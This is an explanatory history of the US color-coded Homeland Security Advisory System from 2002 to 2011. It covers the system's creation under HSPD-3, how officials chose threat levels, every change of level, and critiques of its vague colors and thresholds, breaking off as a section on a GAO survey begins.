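# The US Color-Coded Homeland Security Advisory System, 2002–2011

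## What the color-coded system was and why it was created

The Homeland Security Advisory System (HSAS) was a five-level scale of terrorism risk that the United States government published from March 2002 to April 2011. The levels were green for low, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe. The Attorney General set the level at first, and the Secretary of Homeland Security took over in 2003. Either could set it for the whole country or for one region or industry. Federal agencies had to respond when the level changed, while states, cities, companies and private citizens could respond as they saw fit.

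In practice the government used only the upper part of the scale, and the national level never fell below yellow, where it began. *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen 2007) counts eight moves to orange by the middle of 2007, some of them for a single sector or region. The government raised the level to red once, in August 2006, and only for commercial flights from the United Kingdom. The level did not change after that month, although the system stayed in force for almost five more years.

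### The warnings of autumn 2001

The scale was created to address a communication problem that began within weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks. President George W. Bush set up an Office of Homeland Security in the White House and appointed Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, to lead it. Meanwhile, officials repeatedly issued public warnings. *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman 2015), a Stanford thesis that draws on interviews with former officials, lists FBI alerts on October 11 and October 30, and another in February 2002 based on interviews with prisoners in Afghanistan. Governors also issued warnings. Gray Davis of California announced that al Qaeda was plotting to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge, a claim Grossman calls spurious.

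Ridge's own alert of December 3 shows how little such a warning could convey. According to the White House transcript, *Gov Ridge Holds Homeland Security Briefing* (2001), he told reporters that the volume of threats was above the norm and the sources were more credible than before, but that the information pointed to no target or type of attack. He asked families to report suspicious activity and otherwise go on with their lives. The FBI told 18,000 law enforcement agencies to stay on the highest alert, which had never been lifted. One reporter pointed out that alerts "never seem to get lifted" and asked whether people would become jaded. Another asked whether this alert was more serious than the previous two. Ridge had no scale for comparing them and did not answer directly.

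Gordon Johndroe, who worked in Ridge's office, described the same problem to Grossman years later: "There was no baseline for people to understand what we were saying." People could not tell whether one week's threat was greater than the previous week's.

By March 2002 the government had issued four general warnings, which state and local officials found too vague and a drain on resources, according to *Ridge unveils more specific national alert system* (Government Executive, 2002). Bill Berger, president of the International Association of Chiefs of Police, had asked in November 2001 for a formal scale like the military's, which has five levels, like the color-coded system.

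Ridge told Reuters on December 14, 2001, that the White House wanted a national system to rank the severity of a threat, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Alert fatigue* (2001). His reason was "alert fatigue", meaning that people stop responding when a general alert goes on long enough. Shapiro and Cohen trace the public commitment to a press conference the same month, where Ridge offered the system as a response to dissatisfaction with how general the warnings were. By late February 2002, he was telling the nation's governors that the system was a couple of weeks away. He also called it an "imperfect system" and said that Washington would not mandate its use, as Nextgov reported in *Terror alert system on the way* (2002).

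### What HSPD-3 ordered

Bush signed Homeland Security Presidential Directive 3 (HSPD-3) on March 11, 2002, and Ridge presented the system the next day at Constitution Hall in Washington. Such a directive has the same legal force as an executive order, so the system needed no vote in Congress, but the directive bound only the executive branch.

The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002) gives the system several purposes. The system was to inform federal, state and local authorities and the public about the risk of terrorist acts. It was to provide warnings in the form of graduated "Threat Conditions", and at each one federal agencies would put a matching set of protective measures into effect. It was also to supply a "common vocabulary" for a continuing national discussion about threats, and so help officials and private citizens make their own decisions. An agency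 deciding how many guards to post needs more definite information than a family deciding whether to go to a parade, but the system was to give both the same word and color.

| Color | Word | Risk of attack in HSPD-3 | Use, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Low | Never |
| Blue | Guarded | General | Never |
| Yellow | Elevated | Significant | Starting level, and the national level most of the time |
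| Orange | High | High | Several times, nationally or for a sector or region |
| Red | Severe | Severe | August 2006, for flights from the United Kingdom |

Risk meant both the probability of an attack and its potential gravity, and officials were to set the level by judgment, not calculation. In *Remarks by Governor Ridge Announcing Homeland Security Advisory System* (2002), Ridge says that the country will probably not reach green, the lowest level, until the terror networks "of global reach" have been defeated, and that no one can predict when that will happen.

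The system was binding on the executive branch and "suggested, although voluntary" for everyone else. All federal departments and agencies, except military facilities, had to bring their existing threat scales into line with the new one and follow the level that the Attorney General set. Each agency head had to prepare protective measures for each level and report on them to the president every year. HSPD-3 required each agency to have a plan and use it, but let the agency decide what the plan contained, listing only measures that agencies "should consider".

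Governors and mayors were encouraged to review their own measures in the same way. Ridge said bluntly that the federal government could not mandate the system, and that a governor who took no extra steps in the face of a credible and specific threat was within his rights. Shapiro and Cohen treat this limit as the central fact about any American alert system. National leaders have no statutory authority to order states or private industry to take specific protective steps, so they have to persuade states and companies that the steps are worth the cost.

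Under the White House directive, the Attorney General was to decide case by case whether to announce a threat level publicly, a provision that received little notice at the time. Newspapers mistakenly reported that the public would hear of every change immediately, as Grossman points out.

### The models, and the plan that users would fill in the scale

The designers borrowed from existing alert systems. The White House's *Governor Ridge Announces Homeland Security Advisory System* (2002) notes that the federal government already had many, for areas such as transportation, defense, agriculture and weather, and describes the HSAS as a national framework over them. According to Shapiro and Cohen, Ridge's office drew on the military's Defense Condition system, which grades the readiness of US forces, and on the terrorism warning systems of the Defense and State Departments. Johndroe also mentioned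 the Federal Aviation Administration, the Customs Service and the British. Government Executive's *New national alert system almost completed* (2002) reports that Ridge told the governors the system drew partly on those of Indiana and New York.

Accounts differ on how carefully officials designed the system. Shapiro and Cohen, citing a telephone interview with a federal official, reject the common view that it was thrown together. They call the process "largely a thoughtful attempt" at a graduated scale that its many users would understand. Grossman holds that the administration worked "at warp speed", asked for formal comments only after the launch, and borrowed from systems with quite different missions. None of those systems was aimed at a whole population. The State Department's warnings rated danger abroad and could leave a country at high risk for months or years, the military's Force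 Protection Conditions applied to its own installations, and the Customs scale applied to border inspections.

Grossman's point about the models seems stronger, and as she notes, it does not depend on how long the work took. In the military and diplomatic systems, a senior local official received the general threat level and chose appropriate measures. Under the HSAS, a mayor or chemical plant manager could do the same but did not have to, and often had no plan to follow.

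The designers had an idea for dealing with this, which an official who had worked on the system in Ridge's office described to Shapiro and Cohen in 2005. Washington would set the five levels, and agencies and local officials would have twelve months to say what they would do at each one. Knowing those plans, the Homeland Security Council, the president's cabinet-level committee on the subject, would adjust the alerts, perhaps region by region, to prompt the specific actions it wanted. Users would comply because they would be carrying out their own plans.

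The twelve-month figure comes from that official. The directive set a shorter timetable, with 45 days for comments and another 90 for the Attorney General to recommend refinements to the president, which put the deadline in late July 2002. But the general idea fits what officials said publicly at the time. Ridge said the protective measures would apply only to the federal government "for the moment" and would later extend to every community, with companies joining voluntarily. CBS News reported that officials conceded on launch day that the system did not tell private citizens how to respond. Local governments were supposed to write plans for that.

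Agencies and localities never wrote the protocols. They had more urgent things to do, and Shapiro and Cohen presume that each expected somebody else, or Ridge's office, to do the drafting. This is plausible, because writing a detailed plan takes a lot of work and any one city could hope to copy another's. Few of the comments that did arrive were favorable. The US Conference of Mayors wrote that the system did not meet local officials' need for "accurate and timely information". Some states later wrote their own guidelines, which sometimes conflicted with HSPD-3. The scale therefore went into use without the protocols, which were meant to give each color an agreed meaning for the people receiving it.

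### From the Attorney General to the Secretary of Homeland Security

Ridge announced the system, but in its first year Attorney General John Ashcroft had the power to set the threat level and was required only to consult Ridge. Grossman explains this division of authority as a bargain between an old and powerful Justice Department and a new White House office, both of which wanted to control the most visible piece of counterterrorism policy.

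In the Homeland Security Act of November 25, 2002, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and put it in charge of the advisory system. Bush then amended his directive through HSPD-5 on February 28, 2003, the day before the department began operating. In the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3, as amended by Homeland Security Presidential Directive-5*, the Secretary of Homeland Security, by then Ridge, replaces the Attorney General almost everywhere. The levels and colors did not change, and the system remained voluntary for states and firms.

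The Attorney General kept a role in the system, although Grossman writes that it "faded away entirely". Under the amended text, the Secretary still had to seek the Attorney General's views before assigning a level, except in an emergency, and Ashcroft continued to make announcements. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-9/11 National Threat Notification Efforts* (2005) describes May 26, 2004, when Ridge went on five television shows to tell Americans to go on living their lives. That afternoon, Ashcroft and the FBI director held a press conference to say that al Qaeda intended to attack the United States in the next few months. The threat level stayed at yellow, and when a reporter asked why, Ashcroft replied that the decision belonged to the Homeland Security Council under Ridge.

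### Advisories, bulletins and warnings

DHS also shared threat information through a second channel. *The Homeland Security Advisory System* (Loy, 2004), the deputy secretary's testimony to a House committee, describes two "threat products". Threat Advisories contained actionable information about an incident, or about a threat to critical networks, infrastructure or other key assets, and could recommend protective steps. Information Bulletins contained information of interest to the operators of such facilities that was not timely, specific or significant enough for an advisory. Because both were derived from intelligence, DHS generally shared them only with those who needed to know.

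HSPD-3 mentions neither advisories nor information bulletins. The Department of Homeland Security's website listed them as parts of the HSAS alongside the colors, but Shapiro and Cohen could not establish when they were added, and found that many state homeland security officials did not consider them part of the system. Outsiders also had trouble judging how useful they were. The advisory that accompanied the orange alert of May 2003 named nuclear plants, dams, fuel farms, gas stations, railways, bridges, subways and financial institutions as possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. But this was a redacted public version. According to the Transparency Policy Project, government auditors reviewed a sample of the secret versions in 2004 and concluded that they contained actionable information. Little of this information reached the public. The department's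 *Homeland Security Advisories and Information Bulletins*, a list of items cleared for release up to August 2004, includes five advisories other than computer-security alerts, and all five report a change of color.

The two channels help show the difference between a warning, which calls for immediate action, and an advisory, which only informs people so that they can decide for themselves. The Homeland Security Act gives DHS primary responsibility for "public advisories" and, separately, the task of providing "specific warning information" together with advice on protective measures. DHS's own labels blurred this distinction and nearly reversed it, since its Threat Advisories were the documents closest to true warnings.

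A move to orange was a warning to federal agencies, which then had to put their protective measures into effect. For citizens it was an advisory, and an odd one, since it usually came with advice to carry on as normal. Christopher Shays, the Connecticut Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on national security, objected that nobody tells the public to be brave and stay in the eye of a hurricane. His remark is in the record of a March 2004 hearing, the House Committee on Government Reform's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2004). His vice chairman, Michael Turner, said that airport security staff, first responders and businesses kept asking him what they were supposed to do. Loy had told the other committee a month earlier that threat information and changes of level were "primarily intended for security professionals", and that officials explained them publicly because such information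 tended to get out anyway.

The system lasted seven years after these complaints. In November 2010, the Department of Homeland Security's public web page, *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010), still showed yellow for the country and orange for all flights. Secretary Janet Napolitano replaced the color-coded system with the National Terrorism Advisory System in April 2011, though accounts differ on whether the colors ended on April 26 or April 27.

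## How officials chose the level and what the colors meant

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system between July 2003 and May 2004. It found that DHS had never documented how it assessed intelligence, decided to raise or lower the threat level, or notified other agencies. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004) therefore describes the process mainly from interviews with DHS officials, who may have made it sound more orderly than it was. The report predates the alerts for single industries, so what follows applies most directly to the five national alerts.

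### From intelligence to a color

DHS received information from the CIA, the FBI, state and local police, and the Terrorist Threat Integration Center, a federal office that combined terrorism intelligence. A 2008 Congressional Research Service report on the system also lists the National Security Agency, the Defense Department and the Drug Enforcement Administration. Within DHS, the Information Analysis and Infrastructure Protection directorate kept in touch with all of them and made the first assessment.

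Officials applied the four criteria in HSPD-3: how credible the information was, how well other sources corroborated it, how specific or imminent the threat was, and how grave the consequences would be. A prisoner's claim that al Qaeda plans another large attack may describe a grave threat, but it gives no place or date. An intercepted message that names a building and a day is specific, and a second, independent source would corroborate it. HSPD-3 does not explain how to rank a credible but vague threat against a specific but doubtful one, or how many of the criteria a threat must meet. Its list of criteria is not exhaustive, and at the launch Ridge gave a longer one that included whether the government could deter the attack. He called the outcome a "value judgment".

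DHS then considered how vulnerable the potential targets were, although vulnerability was not one of the four criteria. Officials told GAO that they talked with state and local governments about whether a target needed more security to prevent an attack or limit the damage. If the target looked vulnerable, they would consider raising the level. The same intelligence could therefore lead to different colors, depending on how well guards, barriers and inspections already protected the target.

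Officials then considered how widely the threat extended. If it seemed nationwide, the directorate recommended that the Secretary raise the national level. If it concerned one industry or region, DHS could ask the people responsible for security there to do more, without a public announcement. When GAO reported in June 2004, DHS had never assigned a color to an industry or place, although HSPD-3 had allowed this from the start.

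When the fifth national alert ended on January 9, 2004, Ridge lowered the country to yellow but told selected cities to keep up their precautions, and declined to give details, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Reduces Threat Level for Terrorist Attack*. DHS also asked those responsible for chemical and nuclear plants, transit systems and aircraft to stay on heightened security. Its officials insisted to GAO that none of these sites was at orange, but said that in such cases the department might ask a sector for measures beyond those it had taken during the orange alert. A nuclear plant could therefore have been under tighter security at yellow than at orange, and the public could not have known this from the published color.

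Before changing the national level, the Secretary consulted the Homeland Security Council. Its members included the Attorney General, the secretaries of defense, treasury, transportation and health, the directors of the CIA and FBI, and the chiefs of staff to the president and vice president. If the council could not agree, the President decided.

Officials seem to have disagreed often about whether to raise the level. In May 2005, three months after leaving office, Ridge described "vigorous discussions" on the question and said his leadership team had opposed raising the level "more often than not" because of the effect on the whole country, according to Government Executive's *Former Homeland Security team resisted raising alert levels* (2005). Ridge had by then taken most of the public criticism for the alerts and had an interest in presenting himself as the cautious one. But his account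 is plausible, since his department had to deal with complaints from governors and mayors whenever the level rose.

When deciding whether to lower the level, officials asked whether the period in which they expected an attack had passed and whether the extra security had reduced the threat. In announcing the end of four of the five national alerts, they cited the passing of the September 11 anniversary, the Hajj, Memorial Day and the winter holidays.

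A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized the reasoning behind one decision to lower the alert. The White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, had said that keeping it at "an artificially high level" would undermine the system. The commentary replied that if there had been no real threat, the level had been artificially high from the beginning. This does not follow, because a threat can be real and then pass, and officials can be right to act on evidence that later turns out to be wrong. The commentary's other objection is harder to answer. Ashcroft and Ridge had announced the lower level in a statement that also said al Qaeda was waiting for Americans to become less vigilant. If that was true, lowering the alert could increase the risk. Hurricane forecasters do not have this problem because, as Shapiro and Cohen observe, a hurricane's path does not depend on whether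 anyone issues a warning.

DHS officials told GAO that they took a flexible approach, considered "all relevant factors", and made each decision for its particular time and situation. They said the kind of data they had made the process inherently judgmental and subjective. HSPD-3 had called for judgment, and a formula would have been hard to apply to scattered and partly secret reports. But a written procedure can leave room for judgment while specifying who takes part, which questions they must answer and how they record their reasons. GAO recommended that DHS document how it communicated threat information, but neither of GAO's two recommendations covered how the department chose the level.

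Shapiro and Cohen consider this lack of a visible procedure a serious weakness. They cite psychological research which found that people who do not know whether they can trust an authority respond better to its decisions when they believe its procedures are fair. Mayors and company managers could not see the intelligence, so knowing the procedure would have given them another reason to trust the result. DHS published very little about how the procedure worked.

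### Every change of level

The table lists all the changes, with the reasons officials gave at the time. The number of days runs from the date officials raised the level to the date they lowered it.

| Dates | Level and scope | Days | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 10–24, 2002 | Orange, whole country | 14 | A senior al Qaeda prisoner's account of possible attacks around the September 11 anniversary |
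| Feb. 7–27, 2003 | Orange, whole country | 20 | Reports of al Qaeda planning against apartment buildings, hotels and other lightly guarded targets |
| Mar. 17–Apr. 16, 2003 | Orange, whole country | 30 | Expected attacks in response to a US-led war in Iraq |
| May 20–30, 2003 | Orange, whole country | 10 | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco, and reports of possible attacks in the United States |
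| Dec. 21, 2003–Jan. 9, 2004 | Orange, whole country | 19 | A large increase in threat reports about the holiday season and beyond |
| Aug. 1–Nov. 10, 2004 | Orange, financial sector in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington, D.C. | 101 | Unusually specific information about al Qaeda's intended targets |
| July 7–Aug. 12, 2005 | Orange, mass transit | 36 | The London bombings of July 7 |
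| Aug. 10–13, 2006 | Red, flights from the United Kingdom to the United States | 3 | A plot in Britain to bomb airliners, and a wish to match Britain's own alert level |
| From Aug. 10, 2006 until the system ended | Orange, all other commercial flights, joined by those from the United Kingdom on Aug. 13 | About 1,720 | Possible remaining plotters and imitators |

The five national alerts lasted 14, 20, 30, 10 and 19 days, a total of 93 days. The system was in force for about 3,333 days, so the whole country was at orange for 2.8 percent of the time and at yellow for the rest.

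These figures depend slightly on the source. The Congressional Research Service's table ends the third alert on April 11, 2003, and starts the first one a day late, which reduces the total to 87 days. Ridge's statement, the Department of Homeland Security's *Threat Level Returns to Yellow* (2003), settles the larger difference because it announces the end of the third alert on April 16. The Research Service's table also gives 98 days for the August 2004 alert, although the start and end dates it lists are 101 days apart. Counting both the first and last day of each national alert would raise the total from 93 to 98. By any of these counts, the country was at orange less than 3 percent of the time.

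Shapiro and Cohen count eight moves to orange, including the one for aviation in August 2006. The Congressional Research Service counts seven because it treats the August 2006 alert as a move to red.

All five national orange alerts occurred between September 2002 and January 2004. When the last one ended, the country had been at orange for about 14 percent of the time since the system began. PBS News Hour (2004) reported that alert as the fifth time officials had raised the national level. They never raised it again, so it stayed at yellow for more than seven years, about four-fifths of the time the system existed. HSPD-3 required officials to review the level "at regular intervals" without specifying how often, and any reviews they held after January 2004 left it unchanged.

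The threat level for commercial aviation went to orange, or high, on August 10, 2006, and stayed there until the system ended, a period covering more than half of the system's life. Orange alerts had originally been a response to a particular period of danger, and the national ones had lasted between ten and thirty days, but in aviation orange became the normal level.

Officials' stated reasons for raising the level met the four criteria to widely varying degrees. The September 2002 alert had a source and a date, but the car bomb plans it described targeted US facilities in South Asia. In February 2003, officials named types of buildings but no city. In May 2003, they relied partly on attacks in other countries. They may have had their strongest case for a national alert in December 2003. Ridge said that sources had corroborated some of the specific threats, and that this was probably the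 most significant "convergence of multiple reporting streams" since the system began, according to a transcript published by CNN (2004). But this was his own assessment, and the evidence remained secret.

The August 2004 alert was the most specific, naming an industry and three areas, although critics suspected election-year politics. The Congressional Research Service wrote that officials had otherwise given little detail when they changed the level, except in February 2003, when they named types of buildings. It added that DHS had never explained the sources and quality of the intelligence. People outside the government therefore could not check whether a threat had met the criteria or whether officials had applied them consistently.

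### Why officials never used green or blue

Officials expected from the start not to use green for a long time. Ridge tied it to the defeat of global terror networks, and on the day of the launch he also said it was years away because terrorism might be "a permanent condition" in America, as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Ridge unveils spectrum of warnings*. HSPD-3 states that the United States will remain at risk "for the foreseeable future".

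Blue, defined as a "general risk" of attack, is harder to explain. That definition could have described much of the period after 2004, when officials did not think a nationwide alert was necessary. In his launch remarks, Ridge gave a condition for moving down to green but not for moving down to blue.

The most detailed account of how officials chose the starting level is in the geographer Philip Kirby's doctoral thesis, *A Critical Geography of the Homeland Security Advisory System (2002-2011)* (2013), which draws on Ridge's memoir and interviews with the designers. Ashcroft wanted to start at orange because he thought the country was under siege, while others preferred blue. Bush and Ridge chose yellow, which they thought best reflected the "new normal", and the designers seriously considered printing those words on the scale in place of "elevated".

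Officials had chosen yellow as the normal level, which probably explains most of what happened later, because they then needed a reason to leave it. Intelligence about a plot gave them a reason to raise the level. No comparable event gave them a reason to lower it, because a quiet month could mean that the danger had fallen, that security was working or that the plotters were waiting.

Officials may also have kept the level at yellow partly to avoid blame. An official who lowered it to blue shortly before an attack would have had to explain the decision for years. Shapiro and Cohen report that some scholars saw the whole system as a way to protect officials from blame. A move to blue would also have saved federal agencies little, since most of those that GAO questioned said they regularly operated at high security whatever the color.

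Critics objected that a scale without usable lower levels could not show improvement. In 2009, a task force of security experts and public officials reviewed the system and recommended blue as the new baseline, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe*. It also proposed that the government lower any raised alert within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. Three of the five national alerts and every sector alert at orange had lasted longer than 15 days, and the August 2004 alert had lasted almost seven times that long. The task force was divided over whether to keep the colors at all, but its proposals offered a fairly simple remedy for the fixed yellow level.

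The officials' and critics' arguments are partly compatible. If terrorism was a permanent condition, the government was right not to promise a return to green. But when the level stayed the same for seven years, people could not use it to tell whether the danger was greater than the year before, which is what reporters had asked Ridge in December 2001.

### The stricter standard of September 2003

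By the middle of 2003, officials had raised the national level four times in nine months. On June 5, Ridge announced that DHS would try to develop a way to issue alerts for particular places and regions. In September, after a critical report by the Congressional Research Service, the department adopted a stricter rule for raising the level. According to Shapiro and Cohen, it would now require "credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil".

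Ridge justified the new rule by saying that the country had become safer, so the threshold for moving from yellow to orange was higher than a year earlier. Shapiro and Cohen argue that this makes little sense for a scale with levels such as "significant" and "severe", which do not depend on an objective baseline.

Ridge's argument is better than his critics allow, at least if the level measured the risk that remained after protection. If airports and power plants were better defended, the same plot was less likely to succeed, and the same intelligence justified a lower color. DHS said it took vulnerability into account for this reason. But by the same reasoning, better security had also lowered the everyday risk, and the country should have moved closer to blue, which Ridge did not accept.

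DHS continued to issue general warnings under the stricter rule. On September 4, 2003, it warned of possible al Qaeda plans against aviation, infrastructure and other targets, and on November 21 it warned of a high volume of threat reports during Ramadan. The level stayed at yellow both times, which was consistent with the rule because neither warning named a location. But the public again received the kind of general alert that the colors were supposed to replace.

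It is hard to tell whether the orange alert of December 2003 met the standard. Ridge spoke of corroborated, specific threats, and DHS was concerned about particular sectors and places. But the department publicly mentioned only an increase in credible reports and a period around the holidays.

On July 7, 2005, the day of the London bombings, Michael Chertoff, Ridge's successor, raised the level to orange for subways, commuter and intercity trains, and city buses. He also said that the United States had "no specific, credible information suggesting an imminent attack" at home. Under the department's 2003 rule, the level should therefore have stayed at yellow.

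Still, there was a case for the decision. The attackers had just bombed a transit system in an allied country, and others might have copied them. HSPD-3 allowed officials to consider factors beyond its four criteria, so although Chertoff had broken an internal rule, he had not violated the President's directive. The alert also covered only one part of one industry, as critics of national alerts had wanted.

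Australian officials faced the same question on the same day but left their alert level unchanged. Their four-level public scale measured only the probability of an attack, and they were reluctant to change the level without specific intelligence.

Shapiro and Cohen argue that DHS made the system look arbitrary by lowering the level in August for lack of specific threats, when it had raised the level in July without any. Chertoff's announcement also cited lasting security measures that transit agencies had put in place. Officials gave a similar explanation when they lowered the level in November 2004. In both cases, they lowered the level when protection had improved, whether or not the threat had changed. This fits the idea that the level measured the remaining risk, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that refers only to evidence of an attack.

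Chertoff said he had raised flights from the United Kingdom to red, the system's only red alert, partly to match the level in force in Britain. Three days later he lowered them to orange, but the ban on liquids in carry-on bags, the measure passengers noticed most, stayed in full effect.

### Words without thresholds

HSPD-3 defines the low, high and severe levels circularly, as a low, high or severe risk of attack. It defines "guarded" as a "general" risk and "elevated" as a "significant" risk, which are equally vague terms. None of the five definitions mentions a probability, a number of casualties or a type of intelligence.

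The words used for the levels describe different things. "Low" and "high" are amounts, while "severe" usually refers to how bad an event would be. "General" refers to how widespread a danger is, and "guarded" to the attitude of the people facing it. "Elevated" implies a comparison with a lower, ordinary level, but Bush and Ridge considered the elevated level normal.

According to Shapiro and Cohen, the American Psychological Association pointed out in its April 2002 comments that people interpret "low", "high" and "severe" differently. Two police chiefs who both read "high" might therefore think of quite different probabilities, and the directive gave no way to tell which of them was right.

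An older federal plan had been more explicit. In January 2001, eight months before the September 11 attacks, federal agencies adopted a joint plan, CONPLAN, for responding to domestic terrorism. It had four threat levels, from Level 4 (a minimal threat) to Level 1 (an incident involving weapons of mass destruction). The FBI set the level, and the plan tied specific federal actions to each one. Level 4 threats justified little beyond the normal notifications between agencies. A Level 2 threat called for law enforcement to prevent or stop an attack, and at Level 1 the aim was to protect public health and safety, according to Government Executive's *Agencies adopt plan to fight domestic terrorism* (2001). Shapiro and Cohen add that the plan described in detail what kinds of intelligence would trigger each level.

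CONPLAN shows that the government already knew how to write a scale whose levels officials could check against the evidence, though the comparison is not entirely fair to the HSAS. CONPLAN governed the federal response to a particular threat or incident, and it is easier to define a threshold for a single case than for the condition of a whole country. It was also written for agencies, not the public. Shapiro and Cohen date CONPLAN's replacement to December 2004, which would mean that it overlapped with the color code for more than two years, but Kirby writes that the HSAS replaced it.

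Because the colors had no definite thresholds, other people supplied them. Early drafts of Washington State's homeland security plan described the intelligence that each color required, but the final plan, finished in late 2004, omitted these descriptions, which may have been wrong. *Ridge Hints at Imminent Reduction in Threat Alert*, published in the Los Angeles Times in February 2003 during the second orange alert, included a key to the colors that the paper credited to DHS. In the key, red meant that officials believed an attack was imminent, and blue meant that threats were only moderate. HSPD-3 contains neither definition, and it treats imminence as one of the factors to consider at any level. After September, a new internal DHS rule required evidence of an imminent attack for orange, so a reader who still relied on the key would have wrongly taken imminence as the mark of red.

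### Probability and severity in one color

Officials had to express both the probability of an attack and its gravity as a single level. The American Psychological Association thought this was a mistake and suggested separating the two, so that yellow, for example, might stand for a "low probability of a high-severity event". In the same month, the Partnership for Public Warning, a nonpartisan group that worked for better emergency alerts, wrote to the director of the FBI that the "intentional mixing of risk and probability" would confuse both the people who set the level and those who had to respond to it.

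An example with invented numbers shows what the combined level conceals. Suppose that officials see a 20 percent chance that someone will bomb a commuter station in the next month, and that such a bomb would kill about 50 people. They also see a 0.1 percent chance of an attack with nerve gas that would kill about 10,000. Multiplying probability by deaths gives the expected number of deaths for each threat:

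- Station bomb: 0.2 × 50 = 10
- Nerve gas: 0.001 × 10,000 = 10

An official who ranks threats in this way would give both the same color, perhaps orange, even though they call for different responses. Police can add patrols and search bags to guard against the station bomb, and commuters can use another station for a few weeks. Hospitals can stock antidotes to the nerve gas and investigators can check chemical suppliers, but most commuters can do nothing useful. People who know only that the level is orange cannot tell which threat they face.

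The directive also gives no rule for combining likelihood and severity, and it rules out calculating the level. An official who worries mostly about likelihood might put the station bomb at orange and the nerve gas at yellow, while one who worries mostly about severity might do the reverse. Neither would be misapplying HSPD-3. The Partnership for Public Warning noted that the confusion begins with the officials who choose the level.

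Australia avoided the problem by leaving severity out of its levels, which makes them easier to interpret. But a scale of probability alone would rank the nerve gas far below the station bomb, even though a government might reasonably spend as much on preventing one as the other. Combining probability and severity can make sense when deciding how much to spend in total. Shapiro and Cohen similarly describe the choice facing a mayor or company as a comparison between the cost of protection and the losses expected without it.

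The mayor needs this figure for one city, but a national color doesn't show how likely an attack is, how much damage it might do, or where it might happen. In May 2003, the people running a small rural town and those running the New York subway received the same orange alert, although their expected losses must have differed enormously. The separate ratings for probability and severity that the psychologists proposed would have helped both groups choose suitable measures, but they would still have needed to know the likely location.

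### Colors, numbers and the order of the scale

Most of the people who designed the scale wanted numbers. Mike Byrne, a former New York fire captain on Ridge's staff, proposed colors instead. He told Kirby that firefighters graded victims' injuries from one to three, and new recruits could not tell by intuition whether one or three was worse. He thought everyone in America would know that red was worse than green. Colors would also help people who did not read English well, and hospitals, schools and air-quality agencies already used them.

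Byrne had a point about numbers. CONPLAN gave its worst level the number 1, as does the military's Defense Condition scale, but most people would probably expect a higher number to mean more danger. His argument is stronger for the two ends of the scale than for the middle. He was relying on professional experience, and Kirby's account of the design does not mention any test in which ordinary people ranked the five colors or words.

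The order of green and blue was unclear. The spectrum runs red, orange, yellow, green, blue, so someone who followed it would put blue at the bottom of the scale, while someone thinking of traffic lights would put green there. When DHS asked for comments in 2009, some people complained that the colors did not follow the spectrum, and others asked for numbers, according to Lincoln Daily News (2010). These people chose to write in, so their comments can't be used to estimate how many people would have got the order wrong.

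The designers had made the second-lowest level white, but Bush changed it to blue the day before the launch. John Fenzel, the army officer who led the design work, told Kirby that the change was apparently meant to throw off advance press speculation about the scale. Kirby suggests that white may also have had unwelcome associations, such as surrender. Neither reason concerns whether people would understand the order of the levels. If the change was a mistake, it had little effect, because officials never used green or blue.

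Some specialists doubted that the colors were the main problem. Ergoweb's *Terrorism Alert Scheme Setback Invites Look at “Colorful” Systems*, a 2009 article in an ergonomics trade publication, compares the HSAS with traffic lights, football referees' cards and volcano color codes, which also relied on a few standard colors but had largely escaped ridicule. The article concludes that the HSAS failed for other reasons, mainly because its warnings were too vague to guide anyone's actions.

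Colors can give clear instructions. A driver knows what to do at a red light, and a player who receives a red card has to leave the field. Bruce Lawlor, who had been Ridge's chief of staff, asked whether the government really needed to rely on colors, the Associated Press reported as Ridge was about to leave office. Numbers would have made the order of the levels clearer, provided officials explained which end was worse. But calling orange "level four" would not have given it a threshold, and the level would still have combined probability and severity.

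## What agencies, states and cities did when the color changed

HSPD-3 suggested measures to federal agencies for each color. These were cumulative, so an agency at orange was also supposed to have dealt with the measures for the three lower levels. The table condenses a Congressional Research Service summary.

| Level | Measures for federal agencies |
|---|---|
| Green | Refine planned measures, train staff in the system, assess how vulnerable facilities are |
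| Blue | Check emergency communications, review response procedures, give the public information that would help it react to an attack |
| Yellow | Increase surveillance of critical locations, coordinate emergency plans with other facilities, adjust measures to the threat, put response plans into effect |
| Orange | Coordinate security with police, take extra precautions at public events or move or cancel them, prepare to carry out contingency plans, restrict buildings to essential staff |
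| Red | Add or redirect staff for emergency needs, mobilize specially trained teams, monitor and redirect transportation, close public and government buildings |

This list gave building managers little guidance on what to do differently on a given day. It included more surveillance of critical locations at yellow, but did not specify which locations, how much more, or for how long. Since the country was almost always at yellow, the increase was permanent. The most specific measure for orange was restricting buildings to essential staff. Taken literally, it would have kept much of the federal workforce home for 30 days in the spring of 2003. It is not among the measures that agencies most often reported to GAO. Shapiro and Cohen add that half of the measures for orange and red concern coping with an attack, not preventing one.

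Keeping the list general left room for "agency-specific" measures, which would allow a flexible response, according to the summary published with the White House directive. A detailed checklist could hardly have suited both the Smithsonian Institution and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The armed forces already had a compromise, the Force Protection Condition system, which sets mandatory minimum measures for every installation at each of its five levels and lets local commanders add to them. When DHS went to orange, the Defense Department reviewed the same intelligence and made its own decision about its bases.

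DHS recommended the same measures to states and cities as to federal agencies, and wrote none specifically for state or local officials. The American Red Cross drew up measures for families, schools and businesses at each threat level, and Maryland adopted them. Some cities developed their own measures for orange alerts, including turning on surveillance cameras, canceling police leave, requiring officers to carry masks against chemical and biological weapons, and checking bridges, shopping centers, courthouses and places of worship.

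### GAO's survey

The best evidence on what agencies and states did comes from questionnaires that GAO sent to 28 federal agencies and 56 "states", its term for the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. Twenty-six agencies replied, which accounted for about 99 percent of federal homeland security funding outside defense. Forty-three states replied, or 77 percent. GAO also collected information from 16 cities and counties but treated it only as anecdotal.

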